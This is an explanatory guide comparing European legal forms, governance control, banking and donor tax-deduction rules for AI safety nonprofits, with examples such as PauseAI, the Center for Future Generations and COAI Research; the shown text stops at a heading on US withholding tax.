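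Tax treaties with Canada, Mexico and Israel let some Americans deduct gifts to charities in those countries, but generally only against income from the same country. For Israel, the limit is 25% of the donor's adjusted gross income from Israeli sources, so a donor with $40,000 of such income could deduct up to $10,000. The Canadian treaty makes an exception for gifts to a university that the donor or a family member attends or attended. A safety group in Toronto or Tel Aviv has little reason to base an American fundraising appeal on these rules, since the field's American donors earn most of their money in the US.

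Dutch law is more favourable to foreign charities. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that has also registered as an ANBI with the Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst), according to BERI's *Transparency*. The Belastingdienst's *Application for a decision* states that gifts to an ANBI are deductible from Dutch income and corporate tax. BERI can therefore offer deductions to American and Dutch donors without a second organisation or board.

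## Which legal forms do European groups use?

A European group needs a legal entity of its own before most American funders can pay it directly. The legal form determines who can dismiss the director, how much money the founders must put in, and how much outsiders can learn from the accounts. Tax relief for donors is a separate question.

### Members, a board or shareholders

An *association* is made up of members, who usually meet once a year to approve the accounts and elect a board. They can also vote the board out. A *foundation* has a purpose and a board but no members, so the board is constrained mainly by the foundation's articles and the court or authority that supervises it. A *non-profit company* has shareholders who appoint its managers but may not take the profits.

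Legal forms that share an English name can differ greatly between countries. A German foundation needs starting money and official approval, while a Dutch foundation, or stichting, needs neither. Founders who read that "a foundation" suits a small research group should check which country the advice came from.

The table compares nine common forms, using the capital and accounts thresholds in force in 2025. The times are approximate because notaries, courts and ministries work at different speeds.

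| Form | Founders | Minimum capital | Steps and usual time | Who controls it | Must it publish accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch stichting | 1 | None | Notary's deed and business register; days to a few weeks | The board | If it has ANBI status, or runs a large enough business |
| German association (e.V.) | 7 | None | Founding meeting and court register; one to three months | The members | No general duty |
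| German non-profit company (gGmbH) | 1 | €25,000, half of it before registration | Notary's deed, bank deposit and commercial register; several weeks | The shareholders | Yes, in less detail if it is small |
| German foundation | 1 | No fixed sum, but enough to sustain its purpose | Approval by a state authority; several months | The board | No general duty, but it reports to the authority |
| French 1901 association | 2 | None | Declaration to the prefecture and notice in the official gazette; one to a few weeks | Whoever the articles name, usually the members | Above €153,000 a year in public subsidies or in gifts that earn tax relief |
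| French endowment fund (fonds de dotation) | 1 | €15,000 | Declaration to the prefecture and notice in the official gazette; a few weeks | A board of at least three | Yes |
| Belgian national association (ASBL or VZW) | 2 | None | Written articles filed with the enterprise court; days to a few weeks | The members | Yes, by filing them each year |
| Belgian international association (AISBL or IVZW) | 2 | None | Notary's deed and royal decree; several months | The members, though the articles can vary this | Yes, by filing them each year |
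| Swiss association | 2 in practice | None | Written articles; possible in a day | The members | No general duty |

A German association needs seven founders, which is often the first obstacle for a small team. Three researchers in Berlin would have to find four more people to sign the articles, who would also have a vote on how the group runs unless the articles say otherwise. A court will withdraw the association's registered status if membership later falls below three. A company needs only one founder but requires €25,000 in capital. Founders without that much can start a reduced form of company, the *Unternehmergesellschaft*, with as little as €1 and build up the rest from surpluses.

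A German foundation is rarely practical for a new AI safety group. The state authority must be satisfied that the foundation's assets can sustain its purpose, and authorities commonly look for €50,000 to €100,000 or more. A group that relies on one-year grants has no such assets. A foundation makes more sense for a donor who wants to set money aside for a fixed purpose, because later boards will find that purpose hard to change.

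In France, a 1901 association can take public subsidies, membership fees and private gifts. An endowment fund, a form Parliament created in 2008, relies on private gifts and generally may not take public money. An association is therefore the better choice for a laboratory that hopes for a government contract or subsidy, even if a single donor is ready to supply the €15,000 needed to start an endowment fund.

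Belgium offers its international form only to groups with an international non-profit purpose. This form requires a royal decree, which gives it some prestige among Brussels lobby groups and federations. But the ordinary national association can also have foreign members and work abroad, so a team that needs to hire within a month has little reason to wait for the decree.

Founders have the least to do in Switzerland, where the Civil Code recognises an association once its written articles show that its members intend to form one. Since 2023, an association must enter the commercial register if it mainly collects or distributes money abroad for charitable, educational or similar purposes, though small associations are exempt. This requirement may apply to a Swiss safety group that relies on American grants. Registration requires a person who lives in Switzerland and can represent the association.

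### Setting up a stichting

Several AI safety groups use the stichting, including PauseAI and Legal Safety Lab, which appeared in SFF's 2025 recommendations, and the Existential Risk Observatory. Otto Barten founded the Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021 to inform the public about risks of human extinction. It funded itself at first, and the stichting suits groups that start this way because it requires no minimum capital.

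Only a civil-law notary, a lawyer with official powers to authenticate deeds, can create a stichting. KNB's *F. Werkzaamheden voor oprichten stichting of vereniging*, a checklist from the Dutch notaries' professional body, and the guides of KVK, the Dutch Chamber of Commerce, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The notary checks the founders' identities and settles the purpose with them.
2. The notary drafts the deed. It contains the articles, which cover the name, the purpose, the board's powers and where any remaining assets go if the stichting closes.
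3. The founders receive the draft in good time. The notary can also draw up powers of attorney, which help founders who live abroad.
4. The notary explains the deed and executes it.
5. The notary enters the stichting, its first directors and its ultimate beneficial owners in the registers.

A beneficial owner is normally someone entitled to more than 25% of the assets. Charities rarely have one, and those that don't list their directors in the register instead. The tax office writes to the stichting within two weeks of registration, according to KVK's *Registering a stichting*.

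The notary's fee is the largest cost at this stage. KVK's *The stichting* (2021) put it at €400–1,000 in January 2024, depending on the notary and the complexity of the articles. By July 2026, KVK was quoting €500–1,500 for new businesses and organisations in general. KVK also charges a registration fee. Bookkeeping costs an average of €600–1,800 a year (2024), so over five years it will usually cost several times as much as the notary.

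Since July 2020, a stichting that makes grants has had to keep a private register with the name and address of each recipient and the date and amount of each grant. Training programmes and small funders can easily miss this duty. The tax office can inspect the register. If one grant exceeds 25% of what the stichting can distribute that year, the recipient goes into the register of beneficial owners instead. For a stichting with €100,000 to distribute that year, a €20,000 fellowship belongs in the private register, while a €30,000 grant makes its recipient a registered beneficial owner.

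### Why PauseAI chose a stichting

Before PauseAI had a legal entity, its founder, Joep Meindertsma, wrote to volunteers on its chat server that he wanted a central body to receive funds and coordinate the movement. The Netherlands was the obvious place because he lived there, and he noted that other campaigning organisations, such as Greenpeace, had their headquarters there. He favoured a stichting with ANBI status, partly because a stichting has no members, unlike a *vereniging* (association).

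He didn't explain why he wanted to avoid membership, but a protest movement has an obvious reason to do so. PauseAI invites anyone who worries about AI to join. If those volunteers were voting members, a faction that wanted more radical tactics or a different goal could win a vote at a meeting and take control of the organisation and its bank account. In a stichting, volunteers can debate strategy without being able to replace the board.

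Founders in a hurry can form a vereniging without a notary, according to KVK's *Owners' associations, associations, and foundations*, but it then has only limited legal capacity and its board members risk personal liability. Entering it in the business register reduces that risk, because creditors can then pursue the board members only if they prove that the association isn't paying. A vereniging with full legal capacity needs a notary too, so a group that expects grants saves little by choosing this form.

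Stichting PauseAI has a board of three: Meindertsma as chairman, a treasurer, and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory as secretary. Sharing a director gives a young organisation someone who has already run a stichting, but Barten would need to stay out of any decision about money passing between the two organisations.

The foundation's first financial year runs from February 13, 2024 to December 31, 2025, and PauseAI allows itself six months after that to publish an annual report. An outsider who relies on publication duties might therefore wait until mid-2026, more than two years after the foundation began, for a complete set of figures. A funder that wants the accounts sooner has to ask for them.

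### What public accounts reveal

The Center for Future Generations, a think tank that works on European technology policy from Brussels, is also a Dutch stichting, with its registered address in 's-Hertogenbosch. Its purpose covers climate change and biodiversity loss as well as the risks of AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology. A group does not need a Belgian legal form to work on EU law, but a foreign organisation with an office in Brussels generally has to register that office and follow Belgian employment law.

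Because the foundation has to publish its finances in a standard Dutch form, anyone can follow its growth:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €2,660,000 | €3,730,060 | €5,416,507 |
| Spending | €1,962,502 | €4,796,626 | €7,121,698 |
| Result | €697,498 | −€1,066,566 | −€1,705,191 |
| Staff costs, included in spending | €636,609 | €1,195,123 | €1,973,780 |

The Center for Future Generations' income doubled in two years, but its spending more than tripled. According to its *Standard form publication requirement*, the foundation ended 2025 with a continuity reserve of €464,976, enough for about 24 days at that year's rate of spending. The figures don't show which grants donors have already promised for 2026, so its finances may be more secure than the reserve suggests. A funder can ask the foundation about this, and would have learned less from the public file of a German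 or Swiss association.

Publication also has disadvantages for the group. Staff, rivals and political opponents can read the same form, and in a small organisation the total for staff costs can come close to revealing individual salaries.

### A company for a research group

COAI Research, which studies AI alignment and safety evaluation in Nuremberg, chose the German company form. Its *Help keep humanity in charge of AI development* gives its legal name as COAI gGmbH, where the *g* stands for *gemeinnützig* (public-benefit), and its commercial register number as HRB 42848. German organisations' websites normally carry an *Impressum*, a legal notice with the name, form and registration number, and a French site's *mentions légales* serve the same purpose. Anyone drafting a grant agreement can check these details against the public register.

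COAI hopes to raise €210,000 in 2026, enough for two doctoral positions at €90,000 each and €30,000 of running costs. The €25,000 of capital that German law requires equals about 12% of that budget. Once the company exists, it can spend this capital on salaries and computers, but it can't return the capital to its shareholders while it needs the money to cover its debts.

The company form creates one complication for American grants, because the refund of founders' capital can cause an equivalency determination (ED) to fail. Founders should raise the refund with the notary before signing, because amending the articles later requires another notarial deed and register entry.

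COAI also involves supporters without giving them votes. It may invite donors of €10,000 or more a year to join its supporters' circle, which offers research briefings and conversations with staff. COAI describes this as an expression of thanks that gives donors no contractual rights. An association can similarly create a class of supporting members who pay dues but can't vote.

### Who can remove the founder?

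The gGmbH gives a founder the most secure control. A sole shareholder can appoint and dismiss the managing director at any time and give them binding instructions. Two founders with half the shares each can block one another, so they should agree in advance on how to break a tie. With three equal shareholders, any two can normally dismiss the third as managing director, but the third keeps their shares and voting rights.

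A stichting has no owner, so the founder's power depends entirely on the articles, which set who appoints directors, how long they serve and how many votes a decision needs. On many boards the sitting directors choose their successors. A founder who brings in two colleagues can lose the job if both vote against him and the articles allow it. KVK notes that one person can form the whole board. A sole director can't be outvoted, but there is also no internal check, and a founder with complete control over the money may struggle to get ANBI status. American funders also look into a grantee's managers, and are likely to prefer a board whose other members can block the founder's decisions.

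The greatest risk to an association's founders is that its members can elect a different board, and the risk grows when few members attend meetings. Suppose an association in Berlin has 60 members, of whom 20 usually come to the annual meeting. If 25 people who want a different strategy join beforehand and all attend, they can outvote the regulars and elect their own board, because German law by default requires only a majority of the votes cast.

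Founders can make such a takeover harder when they write the articles:

- The board can decide whom to admit.
- New members can wait six months or a year before they vote.
- Supporters can have a separate class of membership without votes.
- A change to the articles can require a large majority.

Under the German Civil Code, every member must consent to a change of purpose unless the articles provide otherwise, and under the Swiss code, no member has to accept such a change. A faction that takes over the board of a group working to reduce AI risk therefore can't easily change the group's purpose, though it can still change the staff, the budget and the public message.

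French law gives founders more freedom. The 1901 law doesn't require an annual meeting with elections, so the articles can give founders permanent seats or let a small college of members choose the board. Two people in Paris can form an association that works much like a stichting. But keeping too much power may conflict with the tax authority's conditions, so founders may want to read those first.

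Members can keep a board in check and provide money, as well as pose a threat. If a self-appointing board drifts from its purpose, tolerates a poor director or ignores a conflict of interest, nobody inside the organisation has the standing to stop it. A Dutch court can dismiss a stichting's director for serious failings, but somebody has to bring the case, whereas members can act at the next meeting. Five hundred members paying €60 a year also bring in €30,000, and small sums from many people generally help a group pass the American public support test.

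A stichting can gain some of this accountability by adding a supervisory board. KVK's *Board member of a Dutch stichting, rules and duties* explains that supervisory board members oversee the directors and usually can't be directors themselves. This may be more structure than a five-person research team needs. It makes more sense once a foundation spends millions, or when the founder both chairs the board and runs the organisation day to day.

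### Can the founder draw a salary?

Founders often care more about whether they can both control an organisation and earn a living from it than about capital requirements or notary fees. In a gGmbH, one person can do both, because the managing director normally receives a salary and can also be a shareholder. The pay must be reasonable for the work.

The people who control associations and foundations are more often unpaid. Under the German Civil Code, an association's board members work unpaid unless its articles allow payment. KVK says most directors of Dutch foundations (stichtingen) are volunteers, though a foundation can pay attendance fees or employ a director on a salary. An employed director has to do defined work for a defined wage under somebody's authority, which is hard to arrange for a founder who is the only board member.

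PauseAI's foundation can pay staff and freelancers, but board members get only their expenses. A founder who needed a salary would have to leave the board and become an employee, and the remaining board members could then dismiss them. The Center for Future Generations allows every board member except the founder a modest fee for attending board meetings, and it pays its directors and staff at the usual rates for the sector.

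Every form in the table can employ people in its home country once it registers as an employer, but hiring abroad is more complicated. A Dutch stichting that hires a campaigner in London, for example, has to deal with British payroll and employment law. Meindertsma argued in his note that PauseAI would probably need several entities because separate ones could make hiring far simpler.

A second entity needs its own board, accounts and bank account, which is a lot of work to employ one person. A group with one person in each of four countries will usually do better with contractors or an employer of record, which fiscal sponsors also use to hire abroad. A local entity starts to make sense when the group has a real team in a country, or when donors there want tax relief.

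### Opening a bank account

Coefficient Giving requires organisations to have their own bank accounts, so delays at the bank can hold up a grant, as can delays at the registry. Banks ask who controls the organisation, who may sign for it and where its money comes from. A group can answer these questions most easily when an official register already lists its directors.

The stichting has an advantage here, because the notary handles the registration and the founders can order an extract as soon as it is complete. PauseAI's foundation banks with bunq, a Dutch online bank. The Center for Future Generations also used bunq when it published its 2024 accounts, but a year later it held its money at the much larger ABN AMRO. Neither organisation explains its choice, but the second case shows that a foundation can change banks as it grows.

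The founders of a gGmbH have to pay in its capital before the court registers it, so a bank must open an account for a company that doesn't fully exist yet, based on the notary's deed. Many German banks do this routinely for businesses, but a foreign founder with an unfamiliar non-profit is likely to face more questions. The French endowment fund, with its €15,000 in starting capital, can run into similar difficulties.

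A Swiss association can exist from the day of its first meeting, but unless it registers, it has only its articles and minutes to show a bank. Founders may find it worth registering voluntarily for this reason alone. In Belgium, an international association has no legal personality until the royal decree is granted, which can add months.

By default, a Dutch stichting makes a valid contract if all its directors sign. The articles can instead let one or two directors sign for it, which is easier when the board is spread across several countries. KVK expects to be told of board changes within eight days. It warns that these changes may affect the bank account, and that creditors may still pursue a former director whose name remains in the register. An association that elects a new board every year has to report changes more often than a foundation whose directors serve long terms.

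### The EU plan for cross-border associations

None of these forms is easy to use across borders. Many associations that start work in another EU country have to register again or create a new legal entity there. The European Commission estimated that such obstacles affected about 310,000 associations, EUbusiness reported. The Commission proposed a remedy in September 2023, after the European Parliament asked for one in 2022.

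The directive would have required each member state to create a new national form, the European cross-border association. It would have stood beside the existing forms and shared some basic rules across the EU. European Parliament's *European cross-border associations* sets out what such an association could have done:

- It could have registered in one country and received a certificate that the others recognised automatically.
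- It could have moved its registered office to another country without dissolving and starting again.
- It could have sought public funding in every country where it worked, on the same terms as local groups.

This would have let an AI safety association in Paris open an office in Berlin without finding seven founders for a German sister organisation. The Commission expected such a group to save about €2,150 when it started work in a new country. It put the total saving on running costs at up to €770 million a year, or roughly €2,500 for each of the 310,000 associations, which is less than many research groups spend on one conference trip.

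The plan was also limited to associations, so PauseAI's foundation, the Center for Future Generations and COAI's company would have had to form a new entity to use it. Its listed aims did not include tax relief for donors, and it would not have changed how an American funder classifies a group. Civil Society Europe's *Open Letter Stop the ECBA Withdrawal* (2026) supported the directive and stressed that it left most features of the new form to each country's own traditions.

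Parliament backed the proposed directive on March 13, 2024 by 490 votes to 69, with 64 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *European cross-border associations* (2024). The member states' governments also had to agree, but never did. On October 21, 2025, the Commission listed the directive among proposals it meant to withdraw within six months. The list, in a document held by the Council of the EU, gives only general reasons for the withdrawals, such as age, lack of progress, possible burden and a poor fit with the EU's priorities. Two days later, Civil Society Europe complained in its *Work Programme 2026* (2025) that the Commission had already decided to dismantle the unit that worked on the proposal.

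The Commission withdrew the proposal despite the protests. The European University Association, which had hoped that alliances of universities could use the new form, reported the withdrawal and asked the EU institutions to keep working on the idea (ERA Portal Austria, *EUA calls on EC to revive directive on cross-border associations*, June 1, 2026). Parliament can't revive the plan by itself, since only the Commission can normally propose EU laws.

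In March 2026, the European Commission proposed an optional company form called EU Inc., which founders could register within 48 hours for less than €100 and with no minimum capital, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes single corporate structure to cut red tape for businesses*. The Commission asked Parliament and the member states to agree on it by the end of 2026. It designed the form for companies that want investors and share options, and a non-profit that used it would still have to persuade a national tax office that it serves the public. Founders who need an entity now have to choose among the national forms.

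## How can donors at home get a tax deduction?

A group's legal form doesn't make gifts to it deductible. Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) reports, for example, that Dutch law has only one type of foundation, the stichting, and no special form for philanthropy. A stichting may therefore run a research institute or look after a family's property. Donors get tax relief only if the group also meets the tax authority's conditions for serving the public. Dutch and German groups need a decision from the tax office before they can offer deductions. French groups can decide for themselves that they qualify, but risk a fine if they are wrong.

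### ANBI status in the Netherlands

A group applies to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax office, for ANBI status. *Application for a decision Public Benefit Organisation*, the office's form for foreign applicants, says the group will get a reply within eight weeks. The status normally starts on the day the office receives the application, so a group should apply before it first asks donors for money.

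The Belastingdienst's *What conditions must be met by an ANBI?* lists ten conditions. These are the ones most likely to cause trouble for a small AI safety group:

- At least 90% of its activities must serve the public. Under a policy decision of June 2025, so must at least 90% of its spending, according to Forvis Mazars' *ANBI's*.
- Nobody may have majority control over its assets, and no director may have a casting vote or a veto. A board of three with one vote each is acceptable.
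- Board members may receive only their expenses and a modest attendance fee for their board work.
- It may not hold more money than its work reasonably requires. A group that receives a two-year grant in one payment should explain in its policy plan when it will spend it.
- If it closes, all its remaining assets must go to an ANBI or a comparable foreign body with a similar purpose. The office rejects articles that promise this only "as much as possible".

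According to Belastingdienst's *Application form Public Benefit Organisation (PBO)*, the office also regularly rejects applications because the group filled in the form badly or forgot to include the policy plan.

Groups based elsewhere in the EU, or in a country that the Netherlands has designated, can also apply for ANBI status, according to the Belastingdienst's *How do you apply for designation as an ANBI?*. Organisations whose capital is divided into shares cannot apply. A German association could therefore apply, but COAI Research, as a German company, would need another way to offer deductions to Dutch donors.

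An ANBI must publish its policy plan, directors' names, pay policy, activities and accounts online. The tax office can withdraw the status if the group stops meeting the conditions, and can backdate the withdrawal. In July 2025, the Dutch cabinet set out plans to supervise ANBIs more closely.

### Charitable status in Germany

A German group must exclusively, selflessly and directly pursue a purpose on a statutory list. Both its articles and its actual conduct must show this, according to *Vorschläge zur Modernisierung des Gemeinnützigkeits- und Steuerrechts in der 21. Legislaturperiode* (2026), a set of reform proposals from Bündnis für Gemeinnützigkeit, an alliance of charity associations.

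The tax office therefore checks twice. It first examines the group's articles, and a favourable finding lets the group issue donation receipts for up to three years. A new laboratory can thus offer deductions before it has done any research. The office later reviews the group's tax returns and accounts to see what the group did. If satisfied, it issues an exemption notice, which supports receipts for up to five years.

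A German charity generally has to spend its income by the end of the second calendar year after receiving it, so it would have until the end of 2028 to spend a grant received in December 2026. The Tax Amendment Act 2025 exempts charities with up to €100,000 of annual income from this rule, according to a Bundestag paper. COAI's target of €210,000 for 2026 would put it above that limit.

The group can owe the tax office 30% of a gift if it issues a false receipt or spends the money on something that isn't charitable. Donors who relied on the receipt in good faith generally keep their deductions.

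A group can lose its status for a more serious breach. Allianz Rechtssicherheit für politische Willensbildung, an alliance of 240 organisations that wants more freedom for political work, complains in its submission *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf Jahressteuergesetz 2026 (JStG 2026)* (2026) that German law has no milder penalties. If the group breaks the rule on where its assets must go, the tax office can demand ten years of back taxes.

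### Self-assessment in France

A French association can issue tax receipts without prior approval if it is a body "of general interest". It must operate non-commercially, serve more than a closed circle of people and have a purpose listed in the tax code. The people who run it must have no financial interest in its results, although the tax authority tolerates paying a director up to three-quarters of the minimum wage.

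An association that wrongly issues tax receipts owes a fine at the same rate as the donors' tax relief. For €100,000 of receipts to individuals at the usual 66%, the fine is €66,000. The association can protect itself by asking the tax authority for a ruling, known as a *rescrit*. If the authority doesn't answer within six months, it can't impose the fine.

The association must also report each year how many receipts it issued and their total value. It doesn't need approval to issue receipts, so it usually loses the right to do so when an audit finds that it doesn't qualify.

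### Is AI safety a recognised purpose?

None of the three countries lists AI safety as a charitable purpose, so an AI safety group has to qualify under a purpose that is already listed. Germany's list does include chess, carnival, dog sports and amateur radio, according to General-Anzeiger's *Attac ruft im Streit um Gemeinnützigkeit Karlsruhe an*, and parliament added e-sports in 2025.

Research and education are the obvious qualifying purposes, and all three countries recognise them, as US law does. France also recognises spreading scientific knowledge, which suits public talks about AI risk. COAI Research tells donors that gifts for its work on alignment and safety evaluation are deductible in Germany, so AI safety work can qualify there.

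The work must still benefit the public. A laboratory that tests models privately for AI companies may look like a consultancy. A laboratory that withholds results because they could help attackers should record how its work benefits the public anyway, for example by warning the affected developers.

The Dutch headings are broad. ESJ, a Dutch advisory firm, describes a court ruling that accepted a foundation as an ANBI on a broad reading of "welfare". The foundation NLnet has ANBI status with articles that simply commit it to promoting the exchange of electronic information. Groups that campaign politically can also qualify, and PauseAI and several Dutch political parties are ANBIs. A group with PauseAI's aims would find it much harder to get the equivalent status in Germany.

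### The Attac ruling

Attac is a network that campaigns against many aspects of economic globalisation. In 2014, the Frankfurt tax office withdrew Attac's charitable status because it considered the group too political. It objected especially to Attac's campaigns for a tax on financial transactions and a levy on wealth, according to neues deutschland's *Attac reicht Klage in Karlsruhe ein*.

Attac won in a lower court in 2016, but Germany's Federal Fiscal Court (Bundesfinanzhof) overturned that judgment in January 2019 and sent the case back. The lower court then ruled against Attac, and the Federal Fiscal Court dismissed Attac's appeal (Bundesfinanzhof, 2020).

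The court held that influencing political decisions and public opinion is not in itself a charitable purpose, according to PwC Deutschland's *Gemeinnützigkeit und politische Betätigung* (2022). A charity may use political means only to pursue a purpose on the list. Attac relied on political education and support for democracy, but the court read both narrowly. Political education must be open-minded, which rules out pressing people to support particular demands. Supporting democracy means informing people about how the system works.

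An environmental charity can campaign for a law against pollution because environmental protection is on the list. AI safety isn't on it, so a group that campaigns for a ban on advanced AI would probably have to rely on education, as Attac did. It could try other headings, such as consumer protection or disaster prevention, but these are untested for AI. A research institute is safer because, if its study of AI failures ends by recommending compulsory testing, the recommendation is a small part of scientific work.

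The Bündnis für Gemeinnützigkeit reads the law more generously. It argues that charities may join political debates and call for better laws if this serves their purpose, and that the law forbids only support for parties and a general political mandate. The tax authorities' decree also allows *occasional* political activity outside a charity's stated purposes. But this permission isn't in the statute, and a group that campaigns every week can't rely on it.

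Think tanks face a related problem. In January 2026, taz's *Rechtsgutachten zu CDU-Thinktank* reported a legal opinion that R21, a conservative think tank, could lose its charitable status because its papers were programmatic statements without a scientific basis. The campaign platform Campact, which has itself lost charitable status, commissioned the opinion, and no court has endorsed it. Still, an AI governance think tank would be harder to attack on these grounds if it explained its methods and discussed the case against its proposals in its papers.

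Tax offices also withdrew other groups' charitable status within weeks of the 2019 ruling, according to Attac (2024), and many charities have since avoided politics. In July 2026, a Berlin tax office questioned the status of an anti-fascist association over its campaign to ban the far-right party AfD, according to *Linksextremer Verein VVN-BdA bald nicht mehr gemeinnützig?*, an article in Junge Freiheit, a right-wing newspaper hostile to the association.

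Germany's governing parties promised to modernise the list of purposes and simplify the law, but have left the rules on politics alone so far:

- The 2025 act raised several financial thresholds and added e-sports.
- The finance ministry revised its decree on July 2, 2026. Haufe's *Änderungen des AEAO zu steuerbegünstigten Zwecken* lists changes on childcare, losses and business activities, but none on political work. A week later, Bündnis für Gemeinnützigkeit's *Stellungnahme zur Novelle des Anwendungserlasses zur Abgabenordnung (AEAO) vom 02.07.2026* (2026) said that real modernisation was still to come.
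- The Bundestag passed the Annual Tax Act 2026 on November 12. *Jahressteuergesetz 2026* (2026), an investor site's summary of its main points, mentions no change to charity law. The Bundesrat, the upper chamber, is due to vote on December 18.

Attac filed a constitutional complaint in March 2021 and was still waiting for a hearing in April 2024. Haufe's *Bundesverfassungsgericht veröffentlicht Jahresvorausschau 2026* does not list the complaint among the tax cases that the Constitutional Court planned to decide in 2026.

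Founders in Germany who want to do both research and campaigning can set up two bodies, a charity for the research and an ordinary association for the campaign. Gifts to the association aren't deductible, and the charity can't pay for the campaign.

### What a €1,000 gift costs the donor

Suppose a single person with no children and €60,000 of taxable income gives €1,000 to a recognised AI safety group in their own country. The table uses 2026 rates and ignores any effect on other tax credits.

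| | How the relief works | Tax saved | Cost to the donor | Yearly ceiling at this income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, one-off gift | Deduct gifts above 1% of income (at least €60), at 37.56% | €150 | €850 | €6,000 of deductions (10% of income) |
| Netherlands, five-year agreement | Deduct the whole gift, at 37.56% | €376 | €624 | A separate, much higher limit |
| Germany | Deduct the gift, at about 38.4% | €384 | €616 | €12,000 of gifts (20% of income) |
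| France | Subtract 66% of the gift from the tax bill | €660 | €340 | €12,000 of gifts (20% of income) |

The Dutch floor greatly reduces tax relief for small donors. At this income it is €600, so only €400 of a one-off €1,000 gift earns relief. Someone who gives €1,000 a year could instead give €2,000 every second year and deduct €1,400, which saves €526 over the two years instead of €300. The donor can also avoid the floor by signing an agreement to give a fixed amount each year for at least five years. That is a long commitment to a young organisation, but the agreement can provide for payments to stop if the group loses its ANBI status or goes bankrupt.

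Germany's floor is only €36, a flat allowance that covers gifts and certain other expenses, so a donor with none of those other expenses saves about €370 instead of €384. German donors can carry gifts above the ceiling into later years, as Giving What We Can's *Tax deductibility of donations* explains. France also allows this, for up to five years.

A donor's income affects the tax saving differently in each country. A German with €100,000 of taxable income saves 42% of a gift, not counting a small surcharge on income tax. A Dutch donor in the top bracket pays 49.5% tax on the highest part of their income but can deduct gifts at only 37.56%. In France the rate is 66% at every income level, but a donor who owes no income tax gets nothing, because the state doesn't pay out unused relief.

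### Gifts to a charity in another EU country

An EU country that lets donors deduct gifts to charities at home must give them the chance to show that a charity elsewhere in the EU meets the same requirements. The EU's Court of Justice established this in January 2009, in a case about Hein Persche, a German tax adviser. In 2003, Persche gave goods worth €18,180 to a home for elderly people and children in Portugal, and his tax office refused a deduction because the home wasn't in Germany. The court held that this breached the free movement of capital.

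The judgment lets each country set those requirements. It doesn't oblige Germany to accept Portuguese charitable status, and the German tax office can demand evidence from the donor instead of asking Portugal for it.

A German who gives to a Dutch AI safety foundation might have to obtain its articles, accounts and activity reports, and show that they satisfy German law. The foundation could fail even if it is an ANBI, because its articles might lack the wording that Germany requires on remaining assets, or its campaigns might go beyond what the Attac ruling allows. The donor needs the foundation's help with all this, and a small group may not have time to help for a €500 gift.

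Some countries let foreign charities establish in advance that donations to them are tax-deductible. Charities can do this for Dutch donors by obtaining ANBI status, and France can approve charities from elsewhere in the EU. Since 2024, Germany has kept a central register of eligible recipients, which charities in other EU countries can apply to join. A German donor should check the register before giving directly.

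Charities often simplify the EU rules when they advise donors. PauseAI, for example, tells donors in Germany and France that direct gifts to its Dutch foundation aren't deductible, and refers them to local organisations that can pass the money on. Under EU law, those donors could try to claim a deduction by proving that the foundation is comparable to a domestic charity, but few would want to do so for a modest gift.

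*Inspiring colleagues in Luxembourg on effective giving*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares giving €5,000 through an intermediary with giving it directly to a German charity under the EU rule, for a donor who pays tax at 42%. It recommends the intermediary and calls the direct gift "untested but legally plausible". The deduction would save the donor €2,100 in tax. If the intermediary charged 5%, its fee would be €250, so giving directly would be better only if the donor had at least an 88% chance of getting the deduction.

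Britain no longer follows the EU rule. Its tax relief could once cover gifts to qualifying charities in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, but since April 2024 only UK charities qualify. A donor in London who wants relief for a gift to a Dutch foundation has to use a British intermediary, such as the Charities Aid Foundation, which PauseAI recommends.

### How an intermediary passes the money on

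European intermediaries work much like American ones. They own the money, and donors can only recommend a foreign group. An intermediary needs public-benefit status in the donor's country to issue the receipt in its own name. It checks that the group's work fits its own purposes, makes a grant and keeps evidence of how the group spends it. If the group can no longer accept the grant, the intermediary uses the money for something similar.

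The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which researches worst-case risks from advanced AI, relies on two intermediaries. Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and runs a donation platform. Effektiv Spenden is a German donation platform with a Swiss sister organisation. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Donate* sets out these routes:

| Donor's country | Route | Relief |
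|---|---|---|
| UK | Giving What We Can | Gift Aid, which adds 25% to the gift |
| US | Giving What We Can | Deduction |
| Netherlands | Giving What We Can | Deduction |
| Germany or Switzerland | Effektiv Spenden, for gifts above €20,000 | Deduction |
| Elsewhere | Giving What We Can | None |

With Gift Aid, a £1,000 gift becomes £1,250 for the charity, and a donor who pays tax at 40% can also reclaim £250. Donors who have paid less tax in the year than charities claim on their gifts must pay the difference.

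The German minimum prevents many donors from getting a deduction. Someone in Munich with €60,000 of taxable income who gives €5,000 to CLR gets no relief by either route and misses a tax saving of about €1,890. CLR doesn't explain the threshold, but vetting and documenting a foreign grant takes similar work whatever its size, so a minimum may keep the service affordable. The donor could save up and give €25,000 after five years, but CLR would have to wait for the money, and the donor would need three years to deduct it all because they could deduct at most €12,000 a year.

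These arrangements change often. According to an older Center on Long-Term Risk page, a charity called EAF issued the receipts for German and Dutch donors. The center's *CLR Fundraiser 2025* also offered the Effektiv Spenden route to donors in Austria and the Czech Republic, but the current page doesn't mention this option. Donors should check the route just before they pay, because a gift to the wrong body may not qualify for tax relief.

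An intermediary also has to be willing to fund AI safety. GiveWell recommends that French donors use the platform Mieux Donner to give to two global health charities. PauseAI doesn't name a French intermediary, so its supporters have to find one that accepts political campaigning.

### Australia and India

In Australia, donors can deduct gifts of A$2 or more to a charity endorsed as a "deductible gift recipient". Charity registration alone isn't enough, and endorsement is available only in certain categories. An AI safety institute might qualify as an approved research institute, but a group that mainly campaigns may find no suitable category. PauseAI suggests that Australians who want a deduction give through an endorsed charity.

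India requires a separate approval, long known as 80G after its section in the old tax act. Education and other work of general public benefit can qualify, but the charity normally has to be Indian. Donors to most approved charities can deduct half of what they give, counting only gifts up to 10% of their adjusted income. On a gift of ₹100,000, a donor who pays tax at 30% saves about ₹15,000. Donors under the default tax regime, which has lower rates and fewer deductions, can't deduct these gifts, so many Indian donors have no tax reason to choose an approved charity.

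## When is the grant itself taxed?

The US may tax a grant as the money leaves, and the recipient's own country may tax it when it arrives. A tax-exempt charity that does all its work outside the US usually owes nothing to either country. Groups without exempt status, individual researchers, and people who spend part of the grant period in the US are more likely to owe tax.

### US withholding tax

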